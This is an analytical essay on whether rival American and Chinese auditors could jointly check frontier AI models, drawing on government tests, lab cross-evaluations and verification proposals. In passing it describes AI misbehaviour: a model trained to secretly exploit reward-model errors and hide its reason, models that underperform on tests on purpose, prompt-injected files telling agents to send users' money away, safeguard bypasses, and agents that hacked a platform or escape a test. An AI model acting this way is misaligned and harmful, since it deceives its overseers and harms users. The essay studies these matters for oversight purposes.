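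The institutes worked on the same subjects but did not repeat each other's tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes an official description of "separate but complementary tests". Both institutes reported that they could routinely get around the safeguards of the version they tested. They published only the American results in biology, so readers can't compare the two institutes' findings there. A month later the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again presents the British software tests separately, with their own methods and results.

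The two institutes ran different tests, so their results were a poor check on each other. If the British institute had found o1 dangerous and the American one had not, the choice of tasks could have explained the disagreement.

Both institutes later tested several versions of the system Anthropic uses to spot and block attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the system. That is some evidence that government testers find things a developer has missed, though it doesn't show that the second institute found anything the first had missed.

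### A joint test of a Chinese model

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
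| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes published a single set of results without saying which of them ran each test, so outsiders can't tell whether either checked the other's work.

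This is the only one of the government tests in which officials examined a model from a rival country, and no Chinese evaluator took part. Officials in Beijing might doubt an American and British finding that a Chinese model is both weaker and poorly protected. They could at least have someone repeat the tests, because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, but nobody could repeat tests on a model whose weights Pellworth keeps secret.

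Honest testers could still get different results. Suppose Kimi K3's true chance of completing the network attack is 10 percent. A second evaluator who made ten attempts would see no success at all with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

That evaluator might then report that the model can't do it. With 20 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 12 percent, but one institute could make all 20. A second evaluator is worth the cost here only if people don't trust the first one's results.

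The institutes also stopped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI has shown in other work that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. Two evaluators would therefore need to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing limit before treating a difference in results as suspicious.

### When Washington asked the British to wait

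In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes this to Politico, which relied on unnamed sources. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American computer systems were secure before partners saw the models.

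*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI had released three models two days before the story appeared, so British testers may have lost the chance to examine them before release.

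The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The delay was short, but Washington suspended the second evaluator's access by asking two companies, without passing a law or breaking a treaty. That evaluator was from Britain, one of America's closest allies. A Chinese auditor would need much firmer rights, because American officials would have more reasons to delay its work.

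### Three exercises by a network of institutes

The American and British institutes also belong to a network set up in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member.

The network has published three joint exercises. In the first, members tested one model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. According to the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members wrote down their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

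The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same nine members, without the United States, carried out the third exercise.

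The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests of fraud and of leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led tests of cyberattacks. The fraud and leakage tests used two unnamed agents, one large with secret weights and one smaller with public weights. Members translated the 79 fraud tasks and 79 leakage tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

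In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

The extra participants clearly contributed to the tests. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and native speakers checked the translations. A Chinese auditor could likewise test whether Pellworth's safeguards work as well in Mandarin as in English. But the network tested Mandarin without China, so any evaluator with good Mandarin speakers could do the same for Pellworth.

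### Who ran the models

In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran the agents and sent the other members instructions for judging the results. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the documented roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling results to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. The paper separates authority over what to test from control over the computers, data and model access needed for the test. It found the same division in 12 African evaluation projects, where groups that designed a test without controlling these resources were at most partly independent.

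The comparison relies on published documents, which may leave out some of the work, and it doesn't show that Kenya couldn't have run the tests. Running the models also didn't give anyone an obvious chance to cheat, because the members were cooperating to improve their methods.

In a paired audit, by contrast, the Chinese auditor might write the questions while the American auditor runs them on Pellworth's models and sends back the answers. The Chinese auditor would have contributed to the test but couldn't be sure that the answers came from the right model, which is another reason for the two auditors to run the most important tests together.

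### How scoring rules change the result

Seah and colleagues mainly aimed to improve methods, not to rank the two agents. Their scoring rules show how easily two careful evaluators could disagree. If an ordinary task contains a hidden malicious instruction, an agent fails if it refuses the whole task, even though it has done no harm. On a vague task, an agent can also fail because it doesn't know how to use the tools.

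For example, Pellworth's agent attempts 100 vague tasks. It completes 70 safely, leaks private information in 15, and gives up on the other 15 because it can't operate the email program. Under the network's rules, its pass rate is 70 percent. An evaluator who counts only the leaks as failures would report 85 percent from the same records. Both figures would be accurate, but if the agreed standard were 80 percent, one auditor would pass Pellworth and the other would fail it.

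The exercise also had a problem with independence that paired auditors could easily repeat. Two AI models judged each agent's behaviour first, and the human judges could look at those verdicts when giving their own. The members then measured how often the humans and the AI judges disagreed. People who have seen a verdict may be inclined to accept it, so the measured rate of disagreement could be too low. Paired auditors could avoid this by recording their verdicts separately before comparing them, as French audit firms do with their lists of risks.

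### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results on the same day. They wanted to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

*OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic looked for behaviours including flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that the Claude models often declined to answer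 factual questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

Each company published criticism of a competitor's products, and the competitor accepted it. Neither seems to have used the exchange to make wild accusations, probably in part because each knew the other was about to publish a report too. The United States and China could create the same incentive by auditing one company in each country at the same time, but it may not restrain the two governments in a crisis.

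The exchange is weaker evidence about missed findings. The companies tested models that the public could already use, so a serious discovery would have come too late to delay a release. They also used different tests and had different ideas of good behaviour. Anthropic criticised GPT-4.1 for being too helpful, but OpenAI may have overlooked this behaviour, or may have known about it and considered it acceptable.

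### The agreement they didn't sign

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers through an API, the connection software developers use to send requests and receive answers. Only models already on sale were included, and each company promised not to keep the other's data.

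These terms protected secrets well but would have limited the tests. A company testing through an API can't examine a model's internal workings or its training data. If the promise about data covered the test records, the tester might also have been unable to prove a finding later. American inspectors face this problem with "view only" audit papers in China.

Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it, and quotes coverage that calls the reasons "unknown". He offers two possible explanations. A company that released a model after a rival's written warning could face large lawsuits if the model caused harm. A rival could also use the answers it collected to train a cheaper copy of the model, known as distillation.

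Both explanations are plausible, but Ehsan is speculating. The first would apply to any audit that puts warnings in writing, and Ehsan argues that a rule for every company would remove the disadvantage of being the first to accept such an audit. The promise not to keep data would have dealt with at least part of the second. Whatever the cause, two companies that had already tested each other once, and that work in the same city under the same laws, failed to formalize the exchange in a contract.

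### Four teams and one planted flaw

The clearest evidence on several evaluators testing the same model comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams, none of which knew the aim, to look for anything worrying about the model.

The aim was to exploit mistakes in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to train models. One such mistake is giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, so the model would add chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers taught the model to do this and to hide its reason.

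| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's internal workings and its training data | All three found the hidden aim |
| One team | Only the ability to send the model messages and read its replies | Did not find it |

Differences in access probably decided the outcome, since the training data contained direct clues. But with only four teams, the evidence is weak. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less experience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

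If access did decide the outcome, pairing the fourth team with any of the others would have added nothing, because its partner would have found the aim anyway. Pairing two of the successful teams would have confirmed the finding but revealed nothing new. A paired audit in which the American auditor sees everything and the Chinese auditor can only send the model messages would be like pairing the fourth team with a successful one. The Chinese auditor might honestly report finding no problem while the American auditor knew of a serious one.

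The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the teams knew they were in an exercise and had one main flaw to find. In December 2025, UK AISI published results from another auditing game, about models that deliberately do badly on tests. That study compared ten detection methods, so it is more useful for choosing an auditor's tools than for deciding how many auditors to have.

### Estimating what both evaluators missed

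When nobody has planted the flaws, two evaluators can still learn something about what they missed by comparing their lists of the flaws they found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the American auditor finds 10 flaws in Pellworth's model, the Chinese auditor finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The Chinese auditor found 4 of the 10 flaws on the American list, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, the total is

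10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

Together the auditors found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain undiscovered. Auditors can make this estimate only if they search separately and then publish how many findings they shared. The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 can't be used for this estimate because its results aren't separated by institute.

The method also assumes that a flaw on one list is no more likely than any other flaw to be on the other list. Unequal access breaks that assumption. If the Chinese auditor can only send messages to the model, it may find 5 obvious flaws, all of which the American auditor has found too. The formula then gives 10 × 5 ÷ 5 = 10 flaws in total, which suggests that the American auditor has found everything. But the Chinese auditor could not have found the hidden flaws, so the overlap is almost no evidence of how many are left.

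## Proposals to put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's AI labs

A Chinese auditor who can only send messages to Pellworth's model will miss anything that shows up only in the training data or the company's records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies of both countries and could read almost everything there.

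This resembles a paired audit, but the inspectors would check whether companies were obeying an agreed slowdown of AI development. A frontier AI audit checks whether a company's safety and security claims are true.

### What the inspectors could see and enforce

The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, where they could question staff and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips, but they couldn't start or stop a training run.

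AI Frontiers argues that these inspections would be easy to set up because companies already log their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations, then follow up in person.

The inspectors would mainly enforce a limit on AI systems that develop better AI systems with little human involvement. Suppose the agreement bans Pellworth's agents from starting training runs on their own. Inspectors could list the jobs that used the most chips, look up who started each one, and ask that engineer what it was for. They could also limit how long agents work unsupervised.

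Another possible rule would limit post-training, the stage in which developers improve the skills of a model already trained on a huge body of text. The agreement might allow training in medicine and safety but forbid large gains in general ability. Inspectors could test the model before and after this stage and check which skills the training data targets.

Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. An unapproved training run leaves a gap in the records. But an engineer who makes safety tests run faster may also make every other experiment run faster, and an American and a Chinese inspector could disagree in good faith about whether the agreement allowed the work.

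Inspectors also can't read the logs of a lab they don't know about. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. If suppliers sold a million chips to Chinese companies and the companies declared 900,000, someone would have to explain the other 100,000.

This works only if the sales records show where the chips ended up. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it thought buyers there were too likely to divert them (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Satellites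 would probably detect a new data centre with 100,000 chips, but a few thousand diverted chips could be hidden in an ordinary one.

### Do the secrets leak anyway?

The obvious objection is that the inspectors would pass Pellworth's secrets to their own governments. AI Frontiers replies that inspections would add little to the risk of leaks because rival governments can already get these secrets. Researchers change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company chat. Spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can get in through networking software or tampered hardware.

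A determined government could plausibly steal from an AI company. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. The output consists of answers that the models give to users, and a firm that had stolen the weights would have less reason to collect it. Even if the accusation is true, it is therefore weak evidence that the most valuable secrets are leaking too.

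The argument also holds only if nearly all the secrets leak, and leak quickly. A spy gets only what the source can reach, often late, and some of it may be false. An inspector could read the current code and ask the engineer who wrote it to explain it.

Suppose Pellworth develops 100 useful methods in a year, and each gives an advantage for 12 months. Spies get 30 of them, each six months late. If we count the months in which Beijing has a method while it's still useful, then

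theft: 30 × 6 = 180

inspection: 100 × 12 = 1,200

As an invented example, theft might give Beijing 15 percent of what inspection would. AI Frontiers gives no estimate, and its claim is right only if the real share is close to 100 percent.

Stealing a secret is also riskier than being handed it. Prosecutors can charge a spy, the US government can punish a company that uses stolen code, and Pellworth can fix the weakness the thief used. But prosecutors couldn't charge an inspector for reading a file that the agreement allowed her to see. Better security would reduce theft, but it wouldn't stop an inspector from remembering what she read.

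The proposed access doesn't explicitly include the weights, which gives companies some protection. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, the hardware's vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. Pellworth's internal messages would also show which employees can reach the weights. This information could make the weights easier to steal.

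A better defence of the proposal is that a slowdown would make many secrets less valuable. If neither country may train a stronger model, a better training method is of little use. But the method would become useful again as soon as the agreement ended, and the inspectors would still know it.

The two governments would also gain different things. Most observers think China is slightly behind the United States. If so, inspections would show it American methods, while a slowdown could keep it in second place. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Beijing might therefore like the inspections but dislike the slowdown, and Washington might feel the opposite.

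### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, is more cautious. It starts from the idea that governments must first turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "Pellworth used no more than 50,000 chips for this model" rather than "Pellworth develops AI responsibly".

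They then discuss three approaches, oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. Broadly, oversight relies on people such as inspectors, and whole-lab inspection is almost entirely oversight. Proof relies on evidence, often mathematical, that a claim is true, and infrastructure on equipment, such as chips that record what a data centre is doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists similar methods, including audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that provides evidence of what a developer did, and protection for whistleblowers.

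Oversight by inspectors needs the least new technology but exposes the most secrets. A proof can reveal very little secret information, but it only works for a precise claim. Equipment could monitor a data centre continuously, but each government would have to trust devices that the other might have built or tampered with.

Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms differ in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, says many international agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need heavy investment first. David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready to use. He adds that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting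 data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work.

### Checking one claim without showing the model

Suppose Pellworth claims that the model it sells can complete no more than 10 of 100 hacking tasks. The Chinese auditor wants to choose the tasks and keep them secret, because Pellworth could otherwise train the model to fail them. Pellworth wants to keep the weights secret. They could proceed as follows:

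1. Pellworth publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file would change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights.
2. Pellworth and the auditor each encrypt their own files and load them into a sealed area of a chip. The files become readable only inside that area, where even the machine's owner can't look. Engineers call this confidential computing.
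3. The chip runs the model on the tasks and marks the results with a program that both sides have inspected beforehand.
4. The chip releases the score, say 7 out of 100, with a signed statement of which fingerprint it tested. The auditor compares that fingerprint with the published one.

The auditor learns that the claim is true of that file and almost nothing else about the model. This would also solve a problem with joint tests in which one auditor writes the questions and another returns the answers, because the chip's statement shows which model answered.

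An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a pilot of this kind by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The article calls confidential computing probably good enough to begin with. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) likewise favours checking a narrow set of claims while companies withhold their weights, training data and customers' data.

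The fingerprint doesn't show that Pellworth sells that file, or that it has no stronger model. The machines that serve customers would have to report their fingerprints too, and someone would still have to look for undeclared machines. The model could also have learned to do badly on hacking tests.

Beijing would also have to trust the chip, which an American company probably designed. Sceptics worry that governments could extract secret keys from hardware or alter its memory with a laser, according to AI Frontiers. The two sides could repeat the test on a Chinese chip and compare the scores, but then Pellworth would have to load its weights onto a chip that it doesn't trust.

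### Which safety work rivals can share

The sealed test gives a yes-or-no result about a claim Pellworth has already made. Open-ended testing, in which the auditor looks for whatever the model can do, reveals much more. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate this distinction with training data. They class finding out what data a company used as assessment, and confirming that it used a particular dataset as verification.

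They consider four ways in which joint safety work could hurt a country. It could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than the country itself, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. Then they apply these risks to four kinds of work:

| Work to share | Example | Main danger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to check how much computing a training run used | A rival hides a flaw in the method so that it can cheat later | Lower |
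| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A rival uses it to build harmful systems or tampers with it | Higher |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | The tests reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Higher |

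Evaluations are risky partly because testers look for tricks that get the best performance from a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A Chinese auditor who learned a better trick at Pellworth could use it in China the next day.

Rival states have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide one.

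Their ratings are judgements about research projects, and they don't argue that rivals should avoid the harder kinds. Still, a paired audit with access to unreleased models would be one of the more sensitive evaluations. American and Chinese engineers could start with the easier work of jointly building and attacking the sealed test, before anyone used it on a real company.

### The June order and American export controls

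American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". A Chinese auditor could therefore break the rules without taking anything out of Pellworth's office.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to just two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came on 12 June, three days after the models were released. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

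Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases.

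The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the official letter, under which exporting either model no longer requires a licence, "including deemed export or deemed reexport".

The order no longer bars foreigners from these models, but it shows that one agency could stop a paired audit in an afternoon. It would have shut out British auditors as well as Chinese ones. Governments that wanted to keep an audit from being stopped this way would need to exempt the auditors from such orders in the audit agreement itself.

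American export controls now focus more on computing than on model weights. In November the export-control agency formally removed a special category for model weights, part of a 2025 rule it had never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Removing the category makes foreign access to weights somewhat easier legally, but it doesn't give auditors a right to see them.

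### Chinese law on secrets, data and intelligence

Two Chinese laws could obstruct an American inspector in Shenzhen. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and an inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement might count as law enforcement. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying to cover documents and data that bear on national security and interests, even if they aren't state secrets. An engineer who explained a training log to the inspector could reasonably fear being accused of spying.

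Beijing can approve exceptions, as it did for American inspectors of audit firms in 2022. An agreement on AI would need similar approval in advance for files and interviews. If each file needed its own approval, officials could delay access to the files that mattered.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Pellworth would therefore have to assume that Chinese intelligence could demand whatever a Chinese auditor learned, even if the auditor had signed a confidentiality agreement and wanted to honour it. Chinese officials would probably assume much the same about American inspectors, especially after Washington used UN inspections in Iraq for spying.

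### The official talks since September

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Their governments had last held one in May 2024.

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. A summit in Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next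 high-level exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep people in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These topics are the closest the official agenda comes to auditing. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

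A notification system lets the country responsible for an incident decide whether to report it and what to say, while inspection lets the other country look for itself. Suppose Pellworth's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Washington could call Beijing and explain that this was an accident, which might prevent a military response, but Beijing would have to trust the explanation. A Chinese inspector could read the agents' logs and see whether someone had ordered the attack.

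This is not far-fetched, because in July about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

Notification is easier to agree on because neither side has to admit the other's inspectors. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognize shared vulnerabilities and don't have to build strategic trust first. But notification may fail when it is needed. US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Even a system that works for accidents would do nothing about a violation that a government wants to hide.

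The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests another step, AI safety "in parallel", that needs no inspectors. Each country would test its own models but share selected information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. This could improve both countries' audits, but neither would know whether the other had run the tests.

### The case for a rival inspector, and the case against

Each government has reasons to distrust the other's auditors. In June Anthropic promised the US government early access to powerful models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. Goldstein also cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. Officials in Beijing who read this would probably think Anthropic and an American auditor were on the same side. Officials in Washington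 believe that Beijing knew about the copying of American models, so they have as little reason to accept a Chinese auditor's report on DeepSeek.

A rival inspector would want to find violations, and the inspector's own government would be more likely to believe a clean report.

Anthropic's work with the National Security Agency is also a strong argument against admitting a Chinese inspector. An inspector who could read all of Anthropic's messages might learn about operations against China. Anthropic could exclude military work from the inspection, but a company could then hide a forbidden training run by labeling it as military.

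Retaliation is another danger. If Chinese inspectors accused Pellworth of a violation, Washington could expel them or press its own inspectors to accuse a Chinese company in return. AI Frontiers says that if a country refused or withdrew access, its rival could still slow its development by cutting off chip supplies, secretly corrupting training data or attacking the chips with malware. Inspectors who had spent a year inside would know where such an attack would do the most harm, so either country might refuse to admit inspectors at all.

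A government could use even an accurate finding to hurt a rival's lab. Suppose the Chinese auditor finds a real but minor way around Pellworth's safeguards, and Beijing announces it the day before Pellworth sells shares to the public. In June the American government shut foreigners out of two models over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. A rival government would have even more reason to exaggerate such a weakness. Fixed publication dates would help prevent governments from timing announcements to do damage, and a joint agency like the one in Argentina and Brazil could recheck a result before either government announced it.

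### A lab in a third country

If a French company trained a frontier model, American and Chinese auditors would both be foreigners there. They would still be rivals, so each might catch what the other left out. But France would be giving its company's secrets to two competitors that might both benefit from keeping France behind. The French government would probably insist on an inspector of its own.

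Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the members don't trust each other. Smaller countries would have good reason to ask for a say in who inspects them, and would more readily accept an international team than two inspectors from the leading powers. China would probably object to a team drawn only from the existing network of government AI institutes, because it isn't a member.

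Data centres abroad complicate this further. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia on American chips, Malaysia would control the building, China would have the most influence over the company, and the United States could restrict the supply of chips. An inspector who visited only the company's headquarters in China would see the code and messages but would have to trust the company's account of the machines. An inspector in Malaysia could count the chips but might not learn what they were used for. The agreement would have to cover both places, and the same inspectors would need access to both sets of records. Otherwise, the inspections would be split in the same way that let BCCI's managers deceive its auditors.

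## What a second, rival auditor adds: a worked calculation

Nobody has measured how often an American or a Chinese auditor would find a serious flaw in a frontier model. The probabilities below are therefore invented for illustration, except where a study is named. The results show which assumptions matter most, not how well a real paired audit would do.

Suppose an auditor working alone has a 0.6 probability of finding a serious flaw in Pellworth's model if it has one, and a 0.05 probability of wrongly reporting one if it doesn't.

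### Two honest auditors

If two such auditors work independently and either may report, the pair misses the flaw only when both auditors miss it. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair finds the flaw with a probability of 0.84. The probability of a false alarm nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the auditors may report only what both have found, the probability of catching the flaw is 0.6² = 0.36, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.05² = 0.0025.

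Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, derived the same formulas for organisations in which two people judge whether projects are good. They point out that the choice between the rules depends on what to do when the two disagree. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw. Two honest auditors would disagree about 96 of the flawed models and 76 of the sound ones, so a flaw reported by only one of them would be real 56 percent of the time. Acting on such a report makes sense unless a false alarm does at least 1.26 times as much harm as a missed flaw. If only 50 in 1,000 were flawed, a missed flaw would have to be almost four times as harmful as a false alarm to justify acting.

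### Less effort, shared blind spots and secrecy

Free-riding could lower each auditor's chance of finding the flaw. If each finds it with probability q, the pair finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)². When q falls to about 0.37, the pair does no better than one auditor at full effort. Below that, the pair does worse, even though Pellworth has to host two teams.

The auditors may also miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If each misses a flaw with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then

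P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both auditors miss a problem is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. The pair therefore finds it with probability 0.72, and the second auditor adds half as much as it would if the two auditors' misses were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if a quarter of all flaws were invisible to both auditors' methods and each auditor independently missed a fifth of the rest. A third auditor with the same methods would then raise detection only from 0.72 to 0.744, and adding more could never raise it above 0.75. This limit is the best technical reason to choose an auditor trained in another country, provided the training is different.

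The second auditor may be too similar to the first to catch the flaws it misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. Auditors increasingly use AI models to search for flaws, and those models also tend to miss the same things. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared which questions models from six labs got right and wrong, and found an average correlation of 0.43, though it used only 41 questions and warns that the size of the correlation is unstable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Some flaws are hard for everyone to find. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions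 radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

Secrecy rules could do more damage than either problem. If they cut each auditor's chance of finding the flaw to 0.3, the pair's chance would be 0.51, lower than that of one auditor with full access. That could happen if Pellworth withheld its most sensitive files from both auditors because one was Chinese. If the rules affected only the Chinese auditor, the pair's chance would be 0.72.

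Several moderate problems can also combine to make two auditors worse than one. Suppose the American auditor relaxes slightly and its detection rate falls to 0.5, the Chinese auditor's rate is 0.3, and their misses correlate at 0.5. The pair's detection rate is then about 0.54, so one American auditor working at full effort would have audited Pellworth better.

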